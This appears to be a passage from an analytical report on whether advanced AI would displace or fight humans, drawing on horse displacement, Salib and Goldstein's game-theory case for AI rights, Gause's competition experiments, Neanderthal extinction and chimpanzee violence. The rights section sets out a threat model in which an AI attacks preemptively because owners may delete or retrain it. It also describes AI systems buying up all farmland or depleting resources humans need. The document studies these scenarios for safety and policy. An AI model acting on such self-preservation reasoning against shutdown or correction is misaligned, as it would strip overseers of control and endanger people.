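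Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work. In 1956, about a third of farms used horses or mules for at least one day of farm work, often on small fields of cotton or tobacco whose owners could not afford a tractor. But Csorba found that about two-thirds of these farms used them for fewer than ten days that year. This was far too little work to support 26 million horses.

The number of farm horses and mules fell slowly and, at first, mostly without slaughter. Olmstead and Rhode think the tractor almost certainly lowered crop prices by freeing so much land, which would have made it cheaper to keep a horse a farmer already owned. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. Presumably, most of the others died and farmers didn't breed replacements. By 1956, the share slaughtered had reached 49%, and most of the meat went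 into dog and cat food.

The comparison between horses and people fails in several ways. Horses owned nothing and had no vote, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. Humans own almost all the world's land and computers, and many can vote to tax whoever profits from machines. They can also change jobs. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had replaced the work of about 1.7 million farm workers, who could look for work in factories and offices.

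Workers displaced by tractors could move to other jobs because a tractor can do only a few kinds of work. A machine that was better at every job would leave people fewer jobs to move to. What happened to horses is therefore most relevant to people who have only their labour to sell and live in countries that would not support them from the machines' earnings.

### Ants and cleaner fish

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace replies that ants could do many useful things for humans, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue into cracks, checking walls for smoke, or staying out of kitchens. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, so $5 worth of sugar might pay it to keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, probably less than a human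 cleaner would charge.

Grace argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because they cannot tell ants what they want or promise them something in return. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle does not apply to trade between them. She accepts that humans might eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans.

Her argument shows that a large gap in power does not by itself rule out trade. But communication is not enough for trade. Horses understood instructions well enough to plough a field, and people owned them instead of paying them. For people to trade with ants, the ants would also have to keep their side of a bargain, and people would have to lack a cheaper tool for the job. A species that could build tiny robots might have no use for ants, even if the ants could communicate well.

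Humans with no useful work to offer could still agree to move away or not to resist, which takes no skill. The more capable species would value this as long as removing humans would take effort or resources. What humans could get in return would depend on the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides would prefer to conflict.

Very unequal species sometimes help each other. Salib and Goldstein mention the small cleaner fish that swim safely into the mouths of predators and eat the debris on their teeth. Leafcutter ants feed leaves to a fungus and eat what it grows. The fungus no longer produces spores, so it depends on the ants to spread it. In both cases the weaker partner does something the stronger one cannot do for itself. A species that outperformed humans at every task would not need them in this way, so its only reason to trade with them would be comparative advantage.

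### Rights as a way to make trade possible

An AI cannot trade on its own behalf today because the law treats it as property. Salib and Goldstein argue that this makes conflict likely once AI systems are about as capable as people. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, and may delete the first to make room for the second. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first. The company still has an incentive to replace the AI, because it keeps the profit from doing so while everyone shares the risk that the AI fights back.

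They represent the situation with these payoffs, in which "attack" includes switching an AI off or retraining it:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking gets it 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent and 1,000 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, though they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

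A law against deleting AI systems would probably not solve the problem, because an owner could obey it and still give nearly all of an AI's computers to its successor. Humans would also lose whatever such protection gave the AI, so the AI would have reason to doubt that the protection would last. Sometimes no amount of protection works. If a successful attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience attractive to the AI, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

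Salib and Goldstein propose three rights that companies already have:

- **Contract.** A seller who delivers first risks losing the goods, and a buyer who pays first risks losing the money. In their example, each side gets 1 if they don't trade and 3 if they do. A court that makes cheats pay damages removes the reason to cheat.
- **Property.** An AI has no reason to earn anything if its owner can take it away.
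- **Tort.** An AI needs to be able to sue people who damage it, or they could force it to accept bad terms by threatening to destroy it.

The article gives an example of what happens without such protection. Portugal's Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants, many of whom it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners could not recover their loans to merchants it had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese.

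The two sides could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But a court can enforce a small exchange, such as a vaccine for some computing time, and the two sides can repeat such exchanges. At 3 units each, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 units, slightly more than a successful attack.

Attacking is then no longer always the better choice, but it is still the better choice against someone who is about to attack. If V is the total value of trade to each side, trading is better only if the chance that the other side will also trade is greater than:

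1,000 / (V − 4,000)

| Number of exchanges | Value of trade to each side | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 8,000 | 24,000 | 5% |

Small gains from trade would thus do little to keep the peace between two sides that distrusted each other, but large gains could keep it even when trust was low. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, partly so that both sides have time to learn what to expect.

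There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. In all these cases, however, both sides were human, and neither could expect the other's labour to become worthless.

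### How long the gains would last

The model overstates how easily trade would keep the peace. In the model, a side that attacks loses everything it has earned from trade so far and receives only the payoff from the attack. A real attacker would keep its earlier earnings, so at each point it would compare the payoff from attacking only with the gains from future trade.

Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains. They say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange counts for a fraction δ of the one before, even an endless series is worth only:

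3 / (1 − δ)

The whole series of exchanges is worth more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the last (δ = 0.999), even an endless series is worth only 3,000. Peace would then require more valuable exchanges or a less profitable attack.

The risk that trade will end has the same effect as discounting, which is why a widening gap in ability matters. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed last round. If both sides knew when human work would stop being useful, humans would expect an attack then and have a reason to strike earlier, and the AI would foresee this. Trade would then only delay a preventive war, because the reason for it would remain.

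Salib and Goldstein think trade could last a long time. The better an AI is at its most valuable work, the more it loses by doing anything else, so it may gain more from hiring people as it improves. To do without people, it would have to be able to win a war while losing almost nothing, and it would need nearly unlimited resources, or at least enough of any resource that human labour could save. They suggest keeping war damaging to AI with a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AI took over. They accept that giving AIs rights would not protect humans from an AI so powerful that it had nothing to fear or gain from them.

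They also argue that rights are unlikely to make conflict more probable, because without rights an AI of roughly human ability would almost certainly attack. This conclusion depends on the payoffs they chose. If attacking a peaceful opponent yielded 2,900 instead of 5,000, peace would already be possible without rights, and granting them might increase the danger by letting the AI buy what it needed to win.

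The model treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein defend this by arguing that the first human-level AI might have no rivals and that its copies might share its goals. Adding more players has mixed effects. If there were many independent AI systems, one that attacked humans could still trade with the others, so it would lose less by attacking. Among humans, a single company could provoke a conflict by deleting an AI.

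If peace required all of 20 parties to keep the rules, and each was 99% likely to do so, the chance of peace would be only 82%. But human societies survive individual thieves because everyone else has a reason to stop them. AI systems that valued secure property, as Barnett expects them to, might help stop an attacker, unless they expected a share of what it took.

### AI systems as landowners

Peaceful trade could still make AI systems powerful competitors for resources. In the model with 9,900 machine workers, the machines earn 495 of the 1,000 units produced each year. If people own the machines, that income goes to those people, but if AI systems can own property, they can use the income to buy land.

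At a price of 20 years' rent, all the land would cost 10,000 units. If people sold at that price and the AI systems spent all their wages and rents on land, the AI systems would own all of it in about 14 years. The sellers would be rich, but their descendants would have no land and could not live on their wages. The rights would have prevented a war but left humans open to displacement.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and regulators could require them to report how they used their computing power. These duties would make an attack harder to prepare, but an AI could fulfil all of them and still buy up farmland.

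Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves, mainly because a huge population of copies could act together against humans. Limiting copies would also protect wages. In the model, with one machine worker per person, the wage would fall only from 0.5 to about 0.35, which is still enough to live on.

Taxes could support people even if there were no limit on copies. With all 9,900 machine workers, a 5% tax on rent would raise the income of 100 landless people from 0.05 to the 0.3 they need. Salib and Goldstein warn that extremely heavy taxes would destroy the AI systems' reason to trade, but 5% is far from that. The tax would be harder to keep collecting once AI systems owned most of the land, because they would then pay most of the tax and hardly need the work of the people it supported.

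## How one species displaces another without war

A population can die out because another eats its food, even if the two never fight. Moravec had this in mind when he compared people with the marsupials of South America, but nobody can rerun the marsupials' displacement to see what caused it. In the 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause produced the same kind of displacement in test tubes, where he could control the food supply and count the survivors.

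### Two species in a test tube

*The Struggle for Existence* (Gause, 1934) describes experiments with *Paramecium aurelia* and the larger *Paramecium caudatum*, single-celled animals that both eat bacteria. Gause put 20 of each into a tube with 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution, and 20 of a single species into other tubes for comparison. Every day he removed a tenth of the liquid, counted the animals in it and threw them away. He then spun the tube so that the remaining animals sank, drew off the old liquid and added fresh bacteria. The food supply therefore stayed constant and little waste built up.

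Each species did well alone. In one series, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. When they shared a tube, they were eating all the available food by the fifth day, when there were about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. After that, *P. caudatum* dwindled and *P. aurelia* replaced it completely.

Neither species attacked the other. Once there was no spare food, each could grow only by replacing the animals that Gause removed. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so every day it made up its own losses and took over part of the other species' share.

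The bacteria in these tubes produced waste that slowed *P. caudatum*. In later experiments without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* bred faster, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better. Gause concluded that either species could win, depending on whether fast breeding or tolerance of waste mattered more.

Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence*, a textbook figure based on Gause's work, shows that *P. caudatum* could also coexist with a competitor, *Paramecium bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast instead of bacteria.

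### The competition equations

Gause analysed his results with equations that the mathematicians Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka had developed:

dN<sub>1</sub>/dt = b<sub>1</sub>N<sub>1</sub> × (K<sub>1</sub> − N<sub>1</sub> − αN<sub>2</sub>) / K<sub>1</sub>

dN<sub>2</sub>/dt = b<sub>2</sub>N<sub>2</sub> × (K<sub>2</sub> − N<sub>2</sub> − βN<sub>1</sub>) / K<sub>2</sub>

- N<sub>1</sub> and N<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of each species, and t is time. The left side of each equation is the rate at which that species' numbers change.
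- b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub> are the rates at which each species would multiply if it had unlimited room.
- K<sub>1</sub> and K<sub>2</sub> are the carrying capacities, the largest numbers that each species could sustain alone.
- α is the effect of one member of species 2 on species 1, compared with the effect of one more member of species 1. If α is 0.5, two members of species 2 take up as much of species 1's room as one of its own.
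- β is the effect of one member of species 1 on species 2, measured in the same way.

Suppose the carrying capacities are 1,000 for species 1 and 800 for species 2:

| | α | β | Final number of species 1 | Final number of species 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs overlap heavily | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Needs overlap partly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 800 | 400 |

In the first row, species 2 stops growing when N<sub>2</sub> + 1.1N<sub>1</sub> reaches 800. Whenever that happens, there is still room for at least 270 more of species 1. Species 1 therefore keeps growing, which pushes species 2 past its limit and into decline. Once species 1 reaches 1,000, it takes up as much room as 1,100 of species 2 would, but species 2 only had room for 800.

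In the second row, both populations stop growing at 800 of species 1 and 400 of species 2, because 800 + 0.5 × 400 = 1,000 and 400 + 0.5 × 800 = 800. Their total of 1,200 is more than either species could reach alone, because each uses some resources that the other leaves.

Both species survive if α is less than K<sub>1</sub>/K<sub>2</sub> (here 1.25) and β is less than K<sub>2</sub>/K<sub>1</sub> (here 0.8). Less overlap between the species' needs changes the outcome from extinction to coexistence, even if neither species becomes friendlier.

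When two species need exactly the same thing, a small advantage can decide which one survives. Gause calculated that a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*. With coefficients based on those appetites, the competition equations give almost a perfect tie, in which any mixture of the two species that ate all the food could persist. Removing a tenth of the animals each day broke the tie in favour of the species that bred faster.

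The coefficients can be very different in size. Suppose an area can support either 800 people or 100,000 machines, and each machine takes up a hundredth of what one person needs. People have no effect on the machines, so α is 0, and β is only 0.01. Once there are 100,000 machines, they still take up what 1,000 people would need, so the people die out.

### Using up a resource and fighting off rivals

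Ecologists distinguish exploitation, in which one species uses up what another needs, from interference, in which it keeps the other away. Lions exploit when they eat antelope, which leaves less prey for leopards, and interfere when they chase leopards off carcasses. Some animals go further, as chimpanzees do when they kill members of neighbouring groups. Only interference can be conflict in the sense used in the argument from scarcity. The equations don't separate the two, because α and β measure how much one species harms another, not how. The evidence that exploitation alone can displace a species comes from the test-tube experiments.

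A species can also spoil a shared environment. Gause grew two kinds of yeast together and found that both stopped growing before they ran out of sugar, because their own alcohol killed the young buds. With little oxygen, the first kind made about twice as much alcohol for its volume as the second. It held back the second kind's growth about three times as much as an equal amount of the second kind did. Industrial waste heat could harm people in the same way, even if machines and people used different resources.

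### The species that can live on least

The ecologist David Tilman proposed a rule for predicting which species will win a competition for a limiting resource. Each species needs a certain level of the resource, called R*, to replace its losses. As a population grows, it draws the resource down to its own R*. Species that need more than that decline, so the one with the lowest R* outlasts the others.

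In a common version of the model, a species multiplies at a rate of rR/(R + h), where R is the level of the resource, r is the fastest possible rate, and h is the level at which the species reaches half that rate. If it loses a fraction m of its population per day, births equal losses when:

R* = hm / (r − m)

Compare a fast breeder with a frugal species that multiplies at most half as fast but needs less food to get going:

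| | r (per day) | h (mg per litre) | R* if m is 0.2 | R* if m is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breeder | 2 | 50 | 5.6 | 33 |
| Frugal species | 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 40 |

The species that needs less of the resource wins when losses are low, even though it would fill an empty tube more slowly than the faster breeder. When losses are high, the faster breeder wins because replacing them quickly matters more.

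Many laboratory experiments with plankton support the rule. The rule also allows two species to coexist on two resources if each can live on less of a different one, such as nitrogen for one species and phosphorus for the other. In open water, however, many kinds of plankton live together on a few resources, perhaps because conditions change before any one kind can displace the others.

Moravec's software minds would displace people in a similar way, because they could survive when memory was too expensive for a simulated human.

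In Tilman's model, the winning species stops drawing down the resource at some point because it needs the resource too. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, points out that machines could survive in a much wider range of conditions than people. They might gradually deplete or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air until people could no longer live. Machines don't need these resources, so their own needs would not make them stop in time. Farmland seems the most exposed of the three because solar panels and factories would take it directly, while the atmosphere holds an enormous amount of oxygen.

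### Neanderthals and modern humans

In the best-studied meeting of two human species, Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory. Neanderthals emerged in Eurasia about 400,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) dates the spread of modern humans through Eurasia to about 45,000 years ago and the disappearance of Neanderthals to between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. On these dates, the two species overlapped for roughly 4,000 to 6,000 years. Genetic studies find that they had also met much earlier, when modern humans passed genes to Neanderthals 200,000 to 250,000 years ago.

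Amadei and colleagues sort the explanations into four groups, several of which could be true at once:

- **Competition.** Modern humans may have hunted better, eaten a wider range of foods or had a stronger social structure.
- **Small numbers.** Neanderthals may have suffered from inbreeding, trouble finding mates, falling fertility or a run of bad luck.
- **Environment.** Climate swings may have destroyed their habitat, or modern humans may have brought new diseases.
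- **Absorption.** The two species interbred, and Neanderthals may have merged into the larger population.

Offord's *Homo sapiens Might Not Be Responsible for Neanderthal Demise* describes a study that found that small populations, inbreeding and bad luck could have been enough to drive Neanderthals extinct without any competition. How small the populations were is uncertain. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, which models the period in Spain and Portugal, cites or derives estimates of the total Neanderthal population from 5,000 to 150,000.

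New genetic evidence makes inbreeding less likely as a general explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, reports that DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in what is now Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago shows almost no mating between close relatives, including first cousins. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* traces most late European Neanderthals to a single expansion that began in south-western France about 65,000 years ago, and finds that they were genetically very alike. These results are compatible because a population can have little genetic variety and still be large enough for its members to avoid mating with first cousins. Other Neanderthal groups, however, do show signs of inbreeding.

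Modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without being better at anything. Archaeology Magazine's *New Thoughts on the Extinction of Neanderthals* (2017) describes a simulation by Oren Kolodny and a colleague that gave neither species an advantage but let modern humans keep migrating into Europe. In most runs, Neanderthals died out within 12,000 years. The researchers assumed that one species had to disappear, so the simulation is evidence about which one would die out and how quickly but not about whether the two could have coexisted.

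The absorption model of Amadei and colleagues also assumes modern humans had no advantage. Small groups of modern humans from a far larger outside population repeatedly join Neanderthal bands, and each arrival dilutes the Neanderthals' genes. In a simpler calculation, where newcomers contribute 1% of the genes in each generation, the share that remains Neanderthal after n generations is 0.99<sup>n</sup>. With 25 years to a generation, that share is about 13% after 5,000 years and less than 2% after 10,000.

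Amadei and colleagues find that almost complete replacement would take 10,000 to 30,000 years. This is longer than the final overlap, so absorption could explain the whole disappearance only if substantial mixing happened earlier. Absorption would also have been much gentler than starvation, since the Neanderthals' descendants would have lived on among modern humans.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly weakened the case for climate as the sole cause of Neanderthal extinction. *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal* estimated how many people Europe could feed between 55,000 and 30,000 years ago, and found that changes in this number could not explain the extinction. Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) describes a model in which Neanderthals died out in at least four-fifths of the runs.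 Climate rarely wiped them out unless the incoming population of modern humans grew large.

Contact between groups seems to have mattered too. According to ABC Color's *La expansión del Homo sapiens determinó la desaparición del neandertal* (2026), a University of Cantabria study found that the expansion of modern humans was decisive in the Neanderthals' disappearance and that links between groups were important for survival. *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2026) compared the habitats that suited each species. ScienceAlert reports that the best areas for Neanderthals were less well connected than those for modern humans. Ariane Burke calls networks of linked groups "a safety net", because groups in trouble could learn where animals had gone or move temporarily onto a neighbour's land.

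Direct evidence that modern humans killed off the Neanderthals is scarce. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, a study of how much territory suited Neanderthals, notes that proposals of direct confrontations "have not been substantiated". It adds that the mere presence of modern humans may have kept Neanderthals out of the best places to live, citing Gause's work on species that share a niche. Killings may have happened without leaving evidence, since few skeletons survive and many fatal wounds don't mark bone, but the main models all explain the extinction without them.

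The Neanderthals are therefore better evidence for displacement than for war. They are uncertain evidence that the more capable species prevails because of its ability, since modern humans' larger numbers and better-connected groups may have been enough to displace them. Peter Sahlins warns in *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties* (2026) that theories of Neanderthal extinction often reflect the fears of the people who propose them. People who worry about AI may find it especially easy to believe that a cleverer species replaced a less clever one.

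### Species that can plan

The competition equations treat each species' carrying capacity and effect on the other as fixed. These were not quite fixed even in Gause's tubes, where *P. caudatum* at first grew better with its rival than alone, apparently because the extra animals reduced an excess of bacteria. They are much less fixed for people, who can farm, change their diet and invent substitutes.

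Technology can also widen a gap between two populations. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* describes models in which larger populations preserve and improve more of their culture, and better technology supports even larger populations. A group can settle at a small size with simple tools or at a large size with advanced ones. AI systems that used their earnings to build more and better AI could grow through similar feedback.

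Unlike paramecia, a species that plans can choose to consume less than it could. People do this when they set fishing quotas or create nature reserves. Suppose that species 1, in the case where species 2 died out, had chosen to stop at 500 instead of growing to 1,000. Species 2 would then have settled at 250, because 250 + 1.1 × 500 = 800. Such a limit lasts only if someone enforces it, because a group within species 1 that kept growing while the others held back would gain at the expense of both the others and species 2.

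Foresight also matters when one species depends on another. When Gause put *Didinium*, a single-celled predator, into tubes of *P. caudatum*, it ate all the prey and then starved. A predator that understood its situation would have left enough prey alive to breed.

But foresight can also turn a slow displacement into a war. *P. caudatum* could not tell that it was losing, and Neanderthals may not have noticed a decline spread over many generations. People who saw machines taking over their farmland could predict the outcome, and might start a preventive war if they didn't trust the machines to keep to a limit.

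## Food, territory and killing among chimpanzees and early human groups

Premise 4 is that human history shows that competition tends to turn into conflict. For most of that history, people hunted and gathered and left no written record of their conflicts, so researchers look for evidence in old skeletons, reports on small societies, and the behaviour of chimpanzees and bonobos, the two species most closely related to humans.

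### Which chimpanzees kill

Chimpanzee communities defend territories, and males sometimes join forces to kill their neighbours. Some anthropologists blame these killings on human disturbance, such as logging, hunting or feeding the animals. Others think killing is an evolved strategy for gaining food, territory or mates. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, compared the two explanations using records from 18 communities studied for a combined 426 years. The records contain 152 killings, of which 58 were observed, 41 inferred and 53 suspected.

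The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where the forest is relatively undisturbed and nobody has fed the chimpanzees. Bossou, the site that people had altered most, had no killings. This is evidence against disturbance as the main cause, since the most disturbed communities should then have killed most often. A statistical model that used only the number of adult males and the population density had 6.8 times as much support as one that used three measures of human impact.

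ProSocial World's *Chimpanzee violence explained* disputes this, arguing that chimpanzees adapt to local histories of habitat loss, crop-raiding and poaching, which a general disturbance rating might miss. The Rekambo community in Gabon is an exception to the pattern. According to *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees*, it killed 0.8 outsiders a year, more than any other long-studied community except Ngogo, yet it had only seven or eight adult males and about one chimpanzee per square kilometre.

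Hunger does not explain the killings well either. Wilson and colleagues treat a dense population as a sign of plentiful food. Ngogo has 4.5 chimpanzees per square kilometre, a productive forest and well-fed animals. Food can still be scarce enough there to cause competition, because many chimpanzees want the same fruit. But density may also increase killing simply because neighbours meet more often. Its effect becomes uncertain when the analysis includes bonobos or suspected killings.

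The balance of numbers is a better guide to when chimpanzees attack. In 30 killings between communities where observers knew the size of both sides, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one. This suggests that chimpanzees tend to kill when the risk to themselves is low. The bargaining model gives a similar reason to worry about a much stronger species, which would lose little in a fight, though humans and machines, unlike chimpanzees, could negotiate.

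Chimpanzees have also killed gorillas that share their forest. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes two attacks in Gabon in which chimpanzees greatly outnumbered gorillas and killed an infant. The researchers consider competition for food as a possible motive, but the chimpanzees may have been hunting, and two incidents are too few to show which explanation is right.

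### What the Ngogo chimpanzees gained

Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the north-east. In 2009 they moved into that area, which added 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%, to their territory. When John Mitani and colleagues reported this expansion in 2010, it was not clear whether the extra land helped the group to reproduce.

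Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Chance that an infant died before the age of three | 41% | 8% |
| Surviving offspring a female could expect if she lived to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

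The number and ages of females do not explain the rise in births. More abundant fruit does not explain it either, since the share of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion. This is strong evidence that the killers' group benefited, although it comes from a single expansion by one group.

More food is probably only part of the explanation. Chimpanzees from other groups often kill infants, and Ngogo had fewer dangerous neighbours after 2009. The same attacks could therefore have brought both gain and safety, the two benefits Hobbes distinguished. Births and deaths alone are not enough to separate the effects of the two.

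Success may also have helped to break up the group. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Ngogo community split permanently. The community began to polarise in 2015 and had become two groups by 2018, according to the University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026). One group then repeatedly attacked the other, and at least 24 chimpanzees have died, including seven adult males.

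A similar split may have happened at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s. According to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*, males of one faction killed all six males of the other, along with an adult female, over four years. Science Media Centre Spain points out that people had been feeding the Gombe chimpanzees, so human interference was a possible cause there, but feeding cannot explain what happened at Ngogo.

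Mitani, a senior author of the new study, suggests that the Ngogo group simply grew too large. In Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (2026), the researchers list more intense competition for food as one of several factors that may have destabilised it. A summary quoted in the blog post *Chimpanzee civil war after group division* (2026) describes friends becoming enemies without any shortage of food. Neither account shows that competition for food caused the split, but both could be right, because animals in a large group can compete harder for good feeding places even when none are starving.

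### Bonobos

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and they seldom kill. Wilson and colleagues found one suspected killing in a combined 92 years of observing four bonobo communities. At the chimpanzees' average rate, there would have been about 33. The difference is less certain between bonobos and western chimpanzees, which kill much less often than eastern ones.

Bonobos compete for food. When neighbouring communities meet, they often feed in the same trees, and they sometimes injure one another. They also groom and share food with members of the other community. Communities meet more often when food is abundant.

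Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026), in *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, describe the first known death of a bonobo infant after an attack by another community. In August 2024, two communities in the Democratic Republic of Congo met near a fruiting vine. Four females and a male from one community chased and attacked a mother from the other. Fifteen minutes after the attack began, a young female from the attackers' community was carrying the mother's 52-day-old infant. The young female's own mother later took the infant and tried to nurse it, but the infant died the next day.

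Gareta García and colleagues think competition at the vine probably contributed to the attack. They regard the infant's death as a by-product of the attack, since no one was seen attacking the infant during the initial fight and an adult from the rival community cared for it. The case shows that bonobos can fight fiercely near food, but it gives little reason to see them as much more like chimpanzees.

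The distribution of food may help explain that gap. When food is plentiful and predictable, animals can travel in larger parties, so attackers find fewer victims alone. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* offers this as a possible reason for differences between chimpanzee populations, and Wilson and colleagues suggest something similar for bonobos. Food would then affect violence both by giving rivals something to fight over and by changing who can attack safely.

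### Wounds in ancient skeletons

Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in the Nile valley in Sudan, is at least 13,400 years old. Archaeologists excavated it in the 1960s, and it became a standard example of early war. Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues re-examined 61 of the skeletons under a microscope for *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene* (2021). They found 106 injuries that earlier researchers had missed, which raised the number of people known to have been injured from 20 to 41. Arrows or spears had caused many of the wounds.

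About a quarter of the wounded had both healed and unhealed injuries, so they had survived one attack before suffering another. A single massacre would also probably have left unusually many teenagers among the dead, since they are otherwise less likely to die, but the cemetery has no such excess. Crevecoeur and colleagues conclude that the community suffered repeated raids or ambushes.

Some researchers think climate change was probably behind the violence in the Nile Valley at the end of the last ice age. The Nile flooded severely, and groups with different toolmaking traditions crowded into the few areas where people could live. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on whether the dates of the floods and the violence match. We also can't tell from arrow wounds whether the attackers wanted fishing grounds, revenge or captives.

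At Nataruk, near Lake Turkana in Kenya, archaeologists disagree about whether an attack happened. The University of Cambridge's *Evidence of a prehistoric massacre extends the history of warfare* describes the remains of 27 people who lived about 10,000 years ago. Twelve skeletons were fairly complete, and the excavators saw signs of violent death in ten of them, including crushed skulls and stone points lodged in two men. One woman was late in pregnancy, and her position suggested that someone had bound her hands and feet.

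Christopher Stojanowski and colleagues at Arizona State University think Nataruk may have been a cemetery. They argue that soil pressure cracked the skulls, because many cracks form grids instead of spreading out from a point of impact (Arizona State University, *ASU team digs into archaeological argument*, 2016). They also see a link between the age of the bodies and the way they were lying, which would suggest that burial customs changed over time.

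Mirazón Lahr, Rivera and colleagues, in *Reply to Stojanowski et al*, answer that one of the disputed skulls has two separate points of impact with cracks radiating from them. They found bodies and body parts scattered over 20,000 square metres, with no burial pits. Stojanowski's team was not persuaded. Both sides accept that at least one skeleton has a stone point embedded in the bone, so somebody was shot or stabbed. It is still not settled whether a whole group died in one attack.

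Even if there was a massacre at Nataruk, it would be weak evidence for war caused by hunger, because the site was then on a fertile lagoon with fish and fresh water. Marta Mirazón Lahr, who led the excavation, suggests that the attackers may have wanted territory, women, children or stored food. She also says the killings may have been "a standard antagonistic response" to meeting another group.

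Evidence from a single site is rarely enough to test a cause of violence, because there is nothing to compare it with. In *Resource scarcity drives lethal aggression among prehistoric hunter-gatherers in central California* (2016), Mark Allen and colleagues compared different areas, using wounds in thousands of burials from about 1,500 to 230 years ago. They tested whether violence in each area was better predicted by low plant productivity, a measure of scarce food, or by political complexity, since leaders in more complex societies might push people into fighting.

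Wounds from arrows and blades were more common where plants grew less, and scarcity predicted them better than political complexity did. Blows to the head were not linked to either. This study is the best archaeological support for premise 4 among these cases, because it compares many communities and tests a rival explanation. But its measure of plant growth comes from modern satellites, and areas with less plant growth may also have differed in other ways.

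A worldwide comparison by McCool, Vernon and colleagues (2022), *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence*, complicates the result. It found that violence among foragers was highest in productive environments where resources were evenly spread. According to *US homicide rates increase when resources are scarce and unequally distributed*, in societies that wait a long time for a return on their work, such as farming societies, violence instead rose where resources were scarce and patchy. Central Californians stored acorns for the winter, so they may have had more in common with farmers than with foragers who ate what they found that day.

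### Fear of the next disaster

In *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War* (1992), the anthropologists Ember and Ember tested whether scarcity predicts war across many kinds of society. They started from a standard sample of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies and left out those that colonial powers had forced to stop fighting. Two independent coders read descriptions of each society and rated, on a five-point scale, how often it went to war. They also rated three kinds of scarcity: the threat of famine, the threat of unpredictable disasters such as droughts and pests, and chronic shortages such as a yearly hungry season.

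The threat of disasters was the strongest predictor of how often societies fought. The same researchers report in *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (2004) that its effect was about twice that of teaching children to mistrust others, the only other strong predictor. Together the two accounted for half of the variation in the frequency of war, and for two-thirds among societies without a state. Chronic shortage did not significantly predict war once the analysis controlled for other factors.

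Societies that remembered disasters but had not suffered one in the past 25 years fought about as often as those that had. The winners almost always took land or other resources, even when they were not short of anything at the time. Ember and Ember infer that people went to war to protect themselves against losses they expected but could not predict. In later work on eastern Africa, Ember and two colleagues found that unpredictable shortages were again associated with more frequent war in societies without a state.

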